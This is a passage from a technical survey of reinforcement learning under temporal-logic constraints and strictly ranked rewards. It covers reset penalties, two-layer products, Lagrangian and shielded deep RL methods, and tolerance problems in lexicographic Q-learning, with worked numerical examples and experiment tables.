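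An agent that resets forever could collect rewards without meeting the requirement, so the penalty must be large enough to prevent this. Let p_min now be the smallest share of steps that any positional policy that resets forever spends on resets. A policy with a share p ≥ p_min earns at most 1 − p + pc on average, which is negative if c is below −1/p_min, while a policy that stops resetting earns at least 0. For such a c, Kazemi and colleagues prove that every positional policy with the best average reward also has the best satisfaction probability.

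If some policy resets only once in 200 steps, the formula requires a penalty of more than 200, so the designer again has to guess a parameter that depends on the environment. The theorem also holds only for positional policies on the product, which are what Q-learning produces. For the requirement FG A, an agent with unlimited memory could stay in A for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on. It would earn the same long-run average as an agent that never leaves A but would violate the requirement.

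The 2026 paper extends the method to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that the agent cannot keep returning to under any policy, such as a start-up phase. The requirement must then also remain satisfied when any finite beginning of a run is removed. GF A meets this condition, but F A does not, because a run might visit room A only during the start-up phase. If the room is accessible only then, an agent that misses it cannot satisfy F A later.

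### Reward in one layer, proof of compliance in the other

To add a lower-priority reward, Kazemi and colleagues split the product into two layers:

1. In the first layer, the agent earns the ordinary reward.
2. After each step there, it moves to the second layer with probability β.
3. In the second layer, each step earns the ordinary reward plus a negative number c₁, chosen so that even the best step there earns less than the worst step in the first layer.
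4. An accepting transition takes the agent back to the first layer.
5. The agent can also reset the automaton, or return to the first layer without an accepting transition. Either action costs a large penalty.

Here the agent moves back and forth between the two layers for as long as it runs, whereas in the two-phase algorithm for discounted reward it moved to the requirement copy once and stayed there. The moves to the second layer happen at random, so the agent cannot postpone them by replanning.

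In the world with one rewarded and one required state, the agent stays in the rewarded state until it enters the second layer, after 1/β steps on average. It then makes the round trip to the required state, which takes two unrewarded steps. Its average reward is therefore 1/(1 + 2β):

| β | Average steps between checks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.909 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.990 |
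| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 0.999 |

With c₁ = −2, the agent earns about 6 less from the round trip than from two more steps in the rewarded state. If it takes the penalty to avoid the trip, it loses the penalty plus one step's reward, so a penalty above 5 is enough to make it comply.

For requirements like FG A, a check that needs only one accepting transition still discourages the agent from leaving A to earn rewards elsewhere between checks. If the agent leaves A, the automaton can no longer take accepting transitions, and the agent incurs a reset penalty at the next check.

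### Near-optimal, then exactly optimal

The main theorem is about positional policies with the best average reward on the two layers. For any ε > 0, if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough for that β, every such policy meets the requirement with the highest possible probability, and its ordinary average reward is within ε of v*, the best compatible with the requirement.

If no policy can meet the requirement, only the ordinary reward matters, and resets don't affect it. Otherwise, some policy meets the requirement with probability 1, and the proof compares three kinds of policy.

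The agent can repeat some transitions forever without giving up the requirement. Some positional policy that uses only these transitions earns v* in the first layer. The agent can combine this policy with a second-layer policy that heads for an accepting transition. Each check takes a limited number of steps on average, so the total loss shrinks in proportion to β.

Other policies that meet the requirement may have a lower first-layer average. There are only finitely many positional policies, so the gap between v* and the next best average is fixed. For small enough β, the loss from the checks is smaller than this gap.

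The remaining policies either keep resetting or stay forever in the second layer, where every step earns less than the worst step in the first. A policy that keeps resetting does so on a fixed share of its steps, so a large enough penalty makes its average reward lower than that of a policy that meets the requirement. The paper's formula for the penalty assumes this share is at least β. Some policies reset less often and would need a larger penalty, but a finite one is always enough.

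A fixed β always reduces the average reward in cases like the two-state world. To remove the loss, Kazemi and colleagues keep the learned policy but replace β at step i with β(i), which goes to 0 as i grows. The average reward then reaches v* exactly, but the agent needs infinite memory to track the ever smaller values of β(i).

The published theorem requires only that β(i) go to 0, but the sum of all the β(i) must also be infinite. With β(i) = 1/(i + 1)², the expected number of checks over an infinite run is less than one. With probability 1 the checks eventually stop, and an agent in the two-state world then stays in the rewarded state forever, violating the requirement. With β(i) = 1/(i + 1), the sum is infinite, so the agent faces about 13 checks in its first million steps and continues to face new ones forever.

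### Experiments without restarts

The first experiments tested the resets with a single requirement and no other reward. On ten communicating MDPs, Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with Hahn and colleagues' method, which uses a random ending, and Bozkurt and colleagues' method, which uses two discount factors. For each method and MDP, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained each combination for 10 million steps in a single run. Hand-tuning would have proved little, because the older methods might have no settings that work without restarts.

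On many of the examples, every policy the older methods learned had a satisfaction probability of 0, for all 200 combinations. On all ten examples, the new method found a policy that succeeds with probability 1, though only with some of its settings. The result confirms that the disconnected product is a problem in practice, but it doesn't show that learning with average reward works better in general, because the older methods were designed for training with restarts.

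In a second test, the older methods could restart, and every method was tuned by hand. All three then learned optimal policies, and the new method, still without restarts, was the fastest on three examples and tied on a fourth. On a small frozen-lake grid it took 1 second, compared with 20 seconds for the method with a random ending and 10 for the one with two discount factors. But on the two largest products, with about 5,000 and 15,000 states, it took between 1.5 and 5 times as long as the others.

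The 2026 paper then tested the two layers on seven cases that combine a requirement with a reward, again without restarts. Kazemi and colleagues report a satisfaction probability of 1 in all of them:

| Case | States in MDP | States in product | Average reward | Optimum | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state world | 2 | 8 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Vessels | 24 | 576 | −0.100 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 × 4 grid, larger machine | 16 | 512 | 0.004 | 0 | 2.0 |
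| 4 × 4 grid, smaller machine | 16 | 256 | 0.002 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 5 × 5 grid, larger machine | 25 | 800 | −0.001 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 × 5 grid, smaller machine | 25 | 400 | −0.001 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 4 × 7 grid | 28 | 896 | 0.000 | 0 | 1.7 |

Two of the grid averages are slightly above the optimum, which is impossible for a true long-run average, so the figures presumably come from finite runs. The result for the two-state world is also too high for the listed setting of β = 0.05, under which no policy that passes its checks could average more than 0.909. An average of 0.999 corresponds to β = 0.0005, so the agent probably ran with a smaller β after training.

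The experiments use small problems and hand-tuned settings, and they don't include a competing method. They show that the construction works, but not how well it works in large environments or with rare events. Kazemi and colleagues leave function approximation, which replaces the table of estimates with something like a neural network, to future work.

### When "never" becomes "eventually never"

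The method cannot handle safety requirements. For example, "never touch the wire" (G ¬wire) is not an absolute liveness requirement, because a satisfying run fails if we add a first step in which the robot touches the wire.

Kazemi and colleagues note that any satisfiable requirement φ becomes an absolute liveness requirement when written as F φ. For the wire, this gives FG ¬wire, "eventually never touch the wire again". A robot that touches the wire a thousand times and then stops meets this weaker requirement. Penalties in the reward can't limit the number of touches either, because a finite number of penalties has no effect on a long-run average.

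The weaker requirement may be acceptable when violations do little harm and the agent can recover from them, as when a cleaning robot sometimes blocks a doorway while it learns. The method already applies only where recovery is possible, because it assumes that the environment is communicating, which rules out accidents that do permanent damage.

A designer who wants something never to happen can first apply the two-step method for safety, but the deletions may leave a model that is no longer communicating. For example, if the only safe way between two rooms runs in one direction, the robot cannot safely return to the first room, and the guarantees of Kazemi and colleagues no longer apply. The guarantees of Křetínský and colleagues still hold within whichever room the robot ends up in, but they require the map and the bound on the probabilities.

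## Temporal requirements as constraints in deep reinforcement learning

Q-learning's table of estimates works on a grid, but the joint angles of a robot arm vary continuously, so the arm almost never returns to exactly the same state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which applies what it learns in one state to similar ones.

Using a neural network undermines the earlier proofs about weights, which rely on a finite product having finitely many positional policies and therefore a positive gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. A network's parameters can vary continuously, so it can represent infinitely many policies and the gap can shrink to nothing. Researchers who use networks therefore tend to treat the temporal formula as a constraint on an ordinary reward problem, and adjust its weight by trial and error or during training.

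### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) poses an early version of the constrained problem that still amounts to giving the formula strict priority over cost. The agent may use only policies that satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability. Among these it minimises J + w · g, where J is the expected total cost before a run settles into its long-run behaviour, g is the average cost per step afterwards, and w is a weight. Both costs count only the runs that satisfy the formula.

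An example shows why costs alone aren't enough. A computer can send a packet by two routes. On route 1, a hacker always reads the packet but passes it on. On route 2, a hacker steals it with probability p, and otherwise it arrives unread. The sender wants no interference, so route 2 is better because the packet can only arrive unread there. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of R to each step after the packet arrives and S to each step after it is stolen. The average cost is R on route 1 and pS + (1 − p)R on route 2, so route 2 has the lower average cost only if R is greater than S, which means penalising delivery more heavily than theft. Adding a one-off cost for reading the packet wouldn't help, because it disappears from a long-run average.

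The algorithm needs a finite MDP, a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, and a lower bound β on the nonzero transition probabilities. Costs must be positive, so that no policy can go round a free loop forever. It then works as follows:

1. It tries every action in every state about 1/β times to learn which transitions are possible, and computes the accepting end components.
2. In each component it plans the cheapest long-run behaviour, and adds a small probability of a random action so that the agent keeps visiting an accepting state.
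3. It plans the cheapest route into the components, with w · g as the price of entering each one. It caps the cost of getting stuck elsewhere at a large number.
4. It joins the route to the long-run behaviour.

The random actions in step 2 raise the average cost very little. In one of the paper's examples, a loop of two steps costs 4 per step but misses the accepting state, and a loop of three steps visits it at a total cost of 18. An agent that takes the longer loop one time in a hundred has an average cost of about 4.03 per step.

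Voloshin and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about

1/β + (1/ε_V²) · ( |S|² · V̄⁴ / (c_min² · ε_φ⁴) + w² · Σ |Aᵢ|² · c_max² / (1 − Δᵢ)² )

samples of each action in each state. Here |S| is the number of states, V̄ comes from the cap in step 3, and c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest costs. The sum runs over the accepting end components, where |Aᵢ| is the number of states in a component and Δᵢ is closer to 1 the longer the agent's starting point there continues to matter. With probability 1 − δ, the resulting policy is then within ε_φ of the best satisfaction probability and within ε_V of the lowest cost. Halving ε_φ multiplies the first term in the bracket by 16.

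The bound is pessimistic. In a Pacman game where the agent had to eat food and avoid a ghost, the theory requires about 350 samples of each action in each state just to find the end components, but the algorithm found a good policy after 11. A more practical drawback is that an agent relying on random actions may take exponentially long to complete one loop. Voloshin and colleagues suggest adding time limits to the formula or costs that favour returning quickly.

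### A price for violations

For continuous environments, the usual approach is to assign a cost to violations and have the agent maximise its expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit d.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1. Its expected reward is 2v, its expected cost from breaking rules is v², and the limit is 0.25. The answer is v = 0.5, but a learner that sees only the results of trial runs has to find it by search. It can do so with the Lagrangian

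L(v, μ) = 2v − μ · (v² − 0.25),

where the Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 acts as a price per unit of cost. For a fixed μ, this is an ordinary reward to maximise. Its slope in v is 2 − 2μv, which is zero at v = 1/μ, so the robot drives at speed 1/μ, or at full speed if 1/μ exceeds 1.

The price has to move so as to make L smaller. The slope of L in μ is −(v² − 0.25), and a step of size α against that slope gives the update

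μ ← max(0, μ + α · (v² − 0.25)).

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Starting from μ = 0 with α = 1, the search goes like this:

| Round | Price μ | Speed v | Cost v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1.694 | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 1.793 | 0.558 | 0.311 |
| in the limit | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In deep reinforcement learning, a network's parameters replace the speed v. The algorithm improves them by a few small steps between updates of the Lagrange multiplier, rather than solving for the best values each time, and it estimates the cost from recent runs.

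The designer no longer has to guess the penalty for a violation, but the limit usually applies to an expected discounted cost rather than to the probability of violating the formula. Suppose touching the wire has a cost of 1 and the discount factor λ is 0.99. A robot that touches the wire immediately with probability 0.1, and otherwise never, has an expected cost of 0.1. A robot that is certain to touch it after 230 steps has almost the same expected cost, because 0.99²³⁰ is about 0.099. Yet the first robot satisfies "never touch the wire" with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.

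For a safety requirement, a designer could close this gap by assigning an undiscounted cost of 1 to the first violation and no cost to later ones. The expected cost would then equal the probability of a violation. This would not work for a liveness requirement, because there is no particular step at which it is first violated.

### Rewarding progress round the automaton

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures compliance with a reward for each visit to an accepting state. As in one of the earlier translations of a single requirement, this reward is discounted once per visit instead of once per step. V is the expected total of this reward, and R is the expected discounted ordinary reward. The constraint is that V must be the highest any policy can achieve.

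No policy can do better than this limit, so the price never has a reason to fall, and the designer can fix it in advance. The agent then simply maximises R + μV. As with the payment f in the two-phase algorithm, μ only has to outweigh the ordinary reward that a less compliant policy could gain. If every policy short of the maximum V falls short by more than ε, and the ordinary reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, a price of

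μ > (r_max − r_min) / (ε · (1 − λ))

is enough for strict priority. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, μ has to exceed 1,000. The bound depends on the gap ε, which a network's policies may lack. Shah and colleagues give examples of infinite sets of policies that do have a gap, but in practice they tune μ by hand.

Giving the temporal reward a large weight doesn't help if the agent never earns any of it. In a test environment called FlatWorld, a point moves around a plane and has to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while staying out of a blue one. Small purple regions give an ordinary reward. An untrained agent soon reaches a purple region by chance, but it earns nothing for the formula until it has visited all three colours, so it learns to collect purple and ignores the rest.

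Cycle experience replay, or CyclER, pays the agent for getting part of the way:

1. Before training, it lists the paths through the automaton from the initial state to an accepting state, and from each accepting state to the next, leaving out those with detours.
2. After each episode, it cuts the run into pieces at the visits to accepting states.
3. It scores each piece against every listed path. A path with n transitions gives 1/n for each of them that the agent took, but only for the first time within the piece.
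4. It pays the agent according to the path with the highest score.

In FlatWorld, three paths lead to the accepting state: all three colours at once; red, then yellow and green together; or red, then green, then yellow. If an episode ends after the agent has visited red and then green, these paths score 0, 1/2 and 2/3. The rewards follow the third path, so the agent receives 1/3 for reaching red and 1/3 for reaching green. Choosing the path after the episode matters because some paths are impossible, as the first two are here because the yellow and green regions don't overlap. The reward depends on which transitions the agent has already taken, so the agent has to observe them.

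Shah and colleagues prove that the best policy for the shaped reward still has approximately the highest satisfaction probability. They compared CyclER with LCER, an earlier method that rewards only visits to accepting states. Besides FlatWorld, they used ZonesEnv and ButtonsEnv. In ZonesEnv, a robot must keep visiting four coloured regions and loses reward in hazardous areas. In ButtonsEnv, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. In these two environments, CyclER also rewarded movement towards the next region, using a numerical score for how close a condition is to being true. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per run, then the average ordinary reward.

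| Environment | CyclER | LCER | LCER trained without the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatWorld | 2.0; 45.3 | 0.0; 103.4 | 0.8; 30.8 |
| ZonesEnv | 1.8; −27.8 | 0.0; −3.8 | 0.0; −2.7 |
| ButtonsEnv | 2.6; 30.4 | 0.0; 118.8 | 0.6; 13.2 |

With the ordinary reward switched on, LCER never completed the task in any environment. The competing reward only partly explains this failure. Without it (last column), LCER reached accepting states in FlatWorld and ButtonsEnv, but less often than CyclER, and it still reached none in ZonesEnv. The ordinary reward still influenced CyclER. In FlatWorld, an agent trained by the same method on the formula alone made 2.2 visits but collected a reward of only 27.4.

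The effect of μ was abrupt. At μ = 100 the FlatWorld agent made no visits and collected 62.7 in ordinary reward. At 300 it made 2.0 visits and collected 37.2, and at 400 it made 2.1 visits and collected 34.3. Two visits in a finite run are weak evidence that the agent would make visits infinitely often. CyclER also does not help with a formula such as FG x when x is hard to achieve and has no numerical score, because the automaton then has no intermediate steps to reward.

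### Costs for breaking traffic rules

None of the newer deep-learning systems below was tested against CyclER, so their results can't be directly compared with it. PPO-LTL (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) is the closest to the speed example. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard deep-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO-LTL adds an automaton for each rule, which produces a cost when the agent breaks the rule, and a separate multiplier for each cost.

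In principle, the method accepts any LTL formula. But "eventually reach the goal" is never violated at any particular step, so the monitor penalizes the agent at every step until it arrives. This turns the requirement into a preference for speed, which can again make a fast, risky route look better than a slow, certain one.

Zhang and colleagues prove a weak formal guarantee that, on average over training, the updates come near a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve the Lagrangian. How near they come depends partly on the steepest slope the problem allows, and longer training or less noise doesn't shrink that part of the error. The theorem doesn't limit the probability of breaking a rule during or after training.

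They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with three random seeds. The shield in the second row is a filter that replaces unsafe actions before the agent takes them.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 0.072 ± 0.036 |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
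| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Cost for collisions only, loose limit | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

PPO-LTL had a lower collision rate than PPO, although the ranges overlap. Its average number of collisions was higher, at 154.3 with the strict limit and 10.0 with the looser one, against 8.0 for PPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the temporal rules are essential, but the last row makes this doubtful, because an agent with a plain cost for collisions and no temporal rules completed slightly more of the route, with a collision rate well within the spread. In a version of ZonesEnv, PPO-LTL's rate of hitting walls was 4.3% or 4.7%, depending on the settings, against 3.7% for PPO. The monitors added only about 4% to the training time there.

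### Constraining the worst moment

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents an algorithm, ACQL, that gives each step a safety margin c, which is positive while the agent respects the current safety condition and negative when it violates it. The expected value of the lowest margin in the whole run has to be above 0. ACQL constrains this minimum rather than a sum of future costs, which is hard for a network to predict and unnecessary for a designer who cares only whether a run ever becomes unsafe.

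One network estimates future reward and another estimates the lowest future margin, M. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated M is positive, so there is no multiplier and no cost limit to tune. After each step, training moves the estimate of M towards

k · min(c, M′) + (1 − k) · c,

where M′ is the estimate for the next state and action. At k = 0 only the present margin counts. As k rises towards 1 during training, the estimate takes in more and more of the future.

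This constraint doesn't limit the probability of a violation either. If an action leads to a lowest margin of 0.5 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the expected lowest margin is 0.35, so the agent may take the action despite a 10% chance of a violation. The two kinds of constraint agree when the outcome of each action is certain.

ACQL handles formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes FG A. It has no separate ordinary reward. The agent earns 1 at each step in an accepting state, so the method in effect ranks the safety part of a formula above the rest. Because the agent rarely earns this reward, ACQL uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal.

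Manganaris and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the right values for finite MDPs, but the proof doesn't cover the networks they use. It also doesn't guarantee the agent's safety during training, when the agent sometimes acts at random.

The experiments covered five tasks with a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. The hardest task was to go back and forth between two places forever without entering a forbidden region. A test run of 1,000 steps counted as a success if the robot completed at least one round and was never unsafe. ACQL succeeded in 62.5% of runs with the point mass, 82.5% with the quadcopter and 77.5% with the four-legged robot. Two earlier methods, which penalise violations or end the run when one happens, scored 0 with all three. ACQL's advantage was smaller on tasks without a forbidden region, and on one such task with the point mass an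 earlier method succeeded more often than ACQL (98.8% against 83.8%).

Performance depended heavily on both design choices. Removing the relabelling reduced average success on the four tasks that end from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the minimum with a sum of costs reduced success on tasks with safety conditions from 75.4% to 4.6%. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation to visit three places inside a cabinet without hitting the wall or table, then ran it on a real robot arm.

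### Correcting actions during training

A robot learning in a real building needs protection while its policy is still poor, and a shield is meant to provide it. The two-step method for safety has the same effect because it deletes every dangerous action before learning starts. But a shield must predict what an action will do, usually from known dynamics or a simplified finite model of the environment.

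Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, extend shielding from "never" to tasks with deadlines, such as recharging at a moving station within every 90 steps. Their shield computes the spare time b, which for a single task is

b = τ − (distance + s · τ) / (u − d).

Here τ is the time left, s is the target's top speed, u is the robot's top speed and d is the strongest disturbance that might push the robot back. If u − d = 2, s = 0.5 and the charger is 30 metres away, a robot with 90 steps left has 52.5 steps to spare. If the distance stays the same, the spare time runs out when 20 steps are left, and the robot then has to head straight for the charger.

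At every step, the shield corrects the network's action by the smallest amount that keeps b from falling too fast. The agent can therefore collect ordinary reward most of the time and meet the requirement close to the deadline. If the robot's top speed makes the required correction impossible, the shield relaxes the condition by an amount ε. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then at most ε/k steps late, where k is a setting of the shield.

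This guarantee holds during and after training, but it covers only time-bounded formulas. It also assumes that the robot can instantly set its velocity in any direction and starts where it can still meet every deadline. In simulation, the robot met the recharging requirement in 99.56% of training episodes. The rate was 95.2% in a harder task that added two randomly moving targets, each with its own time window. The failures were mainly late arrivals, which matter little on a survey flight but more when the battery is already empty.

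### Limiting the probability itself

If the MDP is finite and its probabilities are known, a planner can directly limit the probability of satisfying a formula, which is usually what designers want. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, maximise the probability of one formula, φ, while keeping the probability of another, ψ, at or above a threshold. Both formulas must be co-safe, which means that finitely many steps are enough to establish that a run satisfies them. A designer can therefore use "visit A and then B" as ψ, but not "never touch the wire".

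The best policy can be one that chooses actions, possibly at random, until the run satisfies one of the formulas, and then switches to whichever policy is most likely to satisfy the other. On a product of the MDP with both automata, the agent can tell from its current state when to switch, and a linear program over expected visits finds the policy. The linear program of Etessami and colleagues already covered ω-regular requirements in general. Xuan and Wang add the proof that this kind of switching is enough for co-safe formulas.

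In one of their examples, half of all runs start in a state where the agent can try for ψ as often as it likes, with a 1-in-10 chance each time, before leaving through a one-way exit that satisfies φ. The other half start in a state where it must make a permanent choice between φ and ψ. If ψ must hold with probability 0.9, the agent should always obtain ψ before leaving in the first kind of run, and choose φ with probability 0.2 in the second. It then satisfies φ with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. A policy does worse if it can't remember whether it has already obtained ψ, or if it never randomises.

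They also tested the method on a 4 × 5 grid where φ was to visit A and then B, and ψ was to visit C. To reach B or C, the robot had to pass traps it could slip into. No policy could reach C with probability above 0.64, so the problem had no solution for higher thresholds. For thresholds between about 0.21 and 0.64, the best policy randomised in only one cell, and each linear program took about 0.002 seconds to solve. The guarantee is exact and holds before the agent takes its first step. However, the method doesn't learn, and it doesn't apply to the continuous environments for which researchers adopted Lagrange multipliers.

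### Formulas the agent has not trained on

Most of these agents learn to satisfy one formula and must be retrained when it changes. Other researchers train one network on many formulas in the hope that it can follow new ones. *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark by Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), tests this ability in 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. Some have moving regions, camera images instead of distance sensors, or several robots that must coordinate. The test formulas include finite sequences of places to reach or avoid, and infinite tasks such as GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

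The five methods compared differ in what they give the network as input. LTL2Action reduces the formula to its unfinished part after every step and encodes that part as a graph. RAD-Embeddings encodes automata instead. GCRL-LTL uses a heuristic to pick a sequence of subgoals, DeepLTL gives the network an encoding of such a sequence, and GenZ-LTL gives it only the current subgoal. Giving the network less makes a new formula look more like those from training, but an agent given only "reach A" can't choose the route to A that leaves it best placed to reach B next.

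Guo and colleagues report that existing methods face new difficulties as formulas and environments become more complex. The benchmark tests only whether agents follow the formula. Its default reward is zero everywhere, so it doesn't show whether an agent that can follow an unfamiliar formula would still do so when an ordinary reward favors violating it.

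## Strict priority among ordinary rewards

A designer can also rank ordinary rewards without a temporal formula. Suppose a robot carries an open tank of water along a corridor. Its owner wants it to deliver as much water as possible, and to save time only if that doesn't reduce the amount delivered. Both objectives are sums of rewards, and the first has strict priority.

In the 1970s, operations researchers studied ranked objectives in known decision processes under the name "ordinal dynamic programming", according to *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015). Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) brought the idea to learning agents in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They considered it most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and the designer wants the one that does best on another criterion.

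### Thresholds

Gábor and colleagues gave each reward except the last a threshold c, beyond which more of it makes no difference. Their agent learns clipped values, using the update

Q(s, a) = min(c, Σ T(s, a)(s′) · (r + λ · max Q(s′, ·))).

With a threshold of 0.9, actions worth 0.93 and 0.97 both get the value 0.9, so the agent chooses between them using the next reward in the priority order.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) shows that this method fails on a common kind of task. A robot's first priority is to reach a goal, which gives a reward only on arrival, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. In a simple version, the direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while a detour that avoids it takes four. With a discount factor of 0.9, only the last move into the goal can reach the threshold c. The move before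 it is worth at most 0.9c, the one before that 0.81c, and so on. The goal reward therefore decides every earlier move, and the robot takes the direct route over the bad tile.

Without discounting, every move, even driving into a wall, is worth c because the robot can still reach the goal later. All moves therefore tie, and a robot that never leaves its starting tile does perfectly on the second objective.

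Wray and colleagues instead let the designer set a tolerance relative to the best achievable value. Tercan and Prabhu compare "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". But a tolerance doesn't solve the tile problem either. If the goal gives a reward of 1, the direct route is worth 0.9 at the start and the detour 0.729, so the tolerance must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour. Wasting one move against a wall never lowers the value by more than 0.1, so the same tolerance lets the robot waste every move.

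### Near-ties

Comparing values still requires some tolerance. Learned values, like estimated satisfaction probabilities, are almost never exactly equal, so under strict comparison the second reward would almost never affect the choice.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a tolerance τ to Q-learning and treats the method of Gábor and colleagues as the case τ = 0. Like Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm, its algorithm keeps a separate table of values for each reward and narrows down the actions one reward at a time, keeping those whose values are within τ of the best.

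The problem is that the agent can use the tolerance again at every decision. Let the water robot's corridor have 50 stretches, each with a careful lane that spills nothing and a fast lane that spills 0.01 of a full tank but saves ten seconds. With τ = 0.01, the robot's choices look like this:

| Stretch | Most water it can still deliver | If it takes the fast lane here | Loss at this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
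| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Each comparison starts from the best result still possible, so earlier spills no longer count. The two lanes therefore count as tied on every stretch, and the robot always chooses the fast one because of the second reward. It arrives 500 seconds early with half its water, although it never gave up more than 0.01 at a time.

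Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove that the total loss on the first reward can be as large as τ/(1 − λ), but no larger. At λ = 0.99 that is 100 times the tolerance, so with τ = 0.01 the robot's loss could reach a full tank on an endless route. To keep its undiscounted loss over the 50 stretches to at most 0.01, the robot would need a tolerance of 0.0002.

This guarantee does not cover the third reward or any later one. Suppose the third objective is to avoid tolls, and only the fast lane charges one. With the tolerance, the robot takes the fast lane to save ten seconds and pays the toll, however high, whereas under true strict priority it would take the careful lane.

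The convergence theorem avoids these losses by requiring a tolerance smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions' values. In the corridor, τ = 0.005 would work. But the estimates must be accurate enough to distinguish a real difference from a tie. If each estimate can be wrong by up to e, two actions with equal values can appear to differ by 2e, and two whose values differ by g can appear to differ by only g − 2e. The tolerance must lie between 2e and g − 2e, so for g = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, e must be below 0.0025. If deliveries varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 1,600 runs per action would reduce the standard error only to 0.0025. As with the weight rule for temporal requirements, the designer needs to know the smallest difference that matters.

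Skalse, Hammond and colleagues also give a policy-gradient version, which adjusts a policy's parameters directly. It improves each reward in turn, using Lagrange multipliers to penalize any shortfall in the higher-priority ones. The tolerance in this version applies to the total expected reward instead of each decision, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the water robot could take the fast lane once but not 50 times.

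They prove convergence for both versions under suitable conditions. They also test the algorithms on balancing a pole on a cart (CartSafe), crossing a grid (GridNav) and driving through a junction (Intersection), and conclude that the methods are practical.

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond convergence in the limit. It gives the first algorithm for several ranked rewards with a proven bound on regret, the reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. The algorithm assumes that transitions and rewards depend linearly on known features.

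### Projecting the gradient

Another approach is to change the direction in which the agent learns. The gradient of a reward is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the first and second rewards. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, a small step along g₂ lowers the first reward. The agent can remove the harmful part by stepping along

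d = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₁|²) · g₁.

For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4), this gives d = (0, 4). The second reward still increases, and the first stays the same to first order.

Each higher-ranked reward allows only directions on one side of a plane through the origin, called a half-space. Several rewards together allow the cone where their half-spaces overlap. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the direction in this cone closest to the lower-ranked reward's gradient.

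Removing harmful parts one at a time may not find the closest allowed direction, because each correction can undo an earlier one. With g₁ = (1, 0, 0), g₂ = (−1, 1, 0) and g₃ = (−1, −2, 5), correcting g₃ for the first reward gives (0, −2, 5). Correcting that for the second gives (−1, −1, 5), which harms the first again. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, which repeats the corrections while keeping track of what each one removed, and approaches the closest allowed direction, (0, 0, 5) in this example. With three objectives, this took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18 to 27 milliseconds for general-purpose solvers, but the advantage disappeared at around 100 objectives.

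Near-ties also occur here, in a different form, because real steps have finite length. Suppose the first reward is −(x² + y²) and the agent is at (1, 0). A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the gradient takes it to (1, 0.1) and lowers the reward from −1 to −1.01. Each further step of this kind lowers the reward by another 0.01, so 50 steps lower it by 0.5, as in the corridor.

Tercan and Prabhu therefore use a narrower cone. Each update direction must be within 90 − Δ degrees of the gradient of every higher-priority reward, so each step also improves those rewards slightly. In a test with six objectives, where the agent had to find a particular fruit in a binary tree, ordinary half-spaces failed but the narrower cone succeeded with a suitable Δ. The cone was less reliable in a maze where reaching a goal had priority over avoiding bad tiles. Only 4 of 10 training runs there found a policy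 that succeeded at least 90% of the time.

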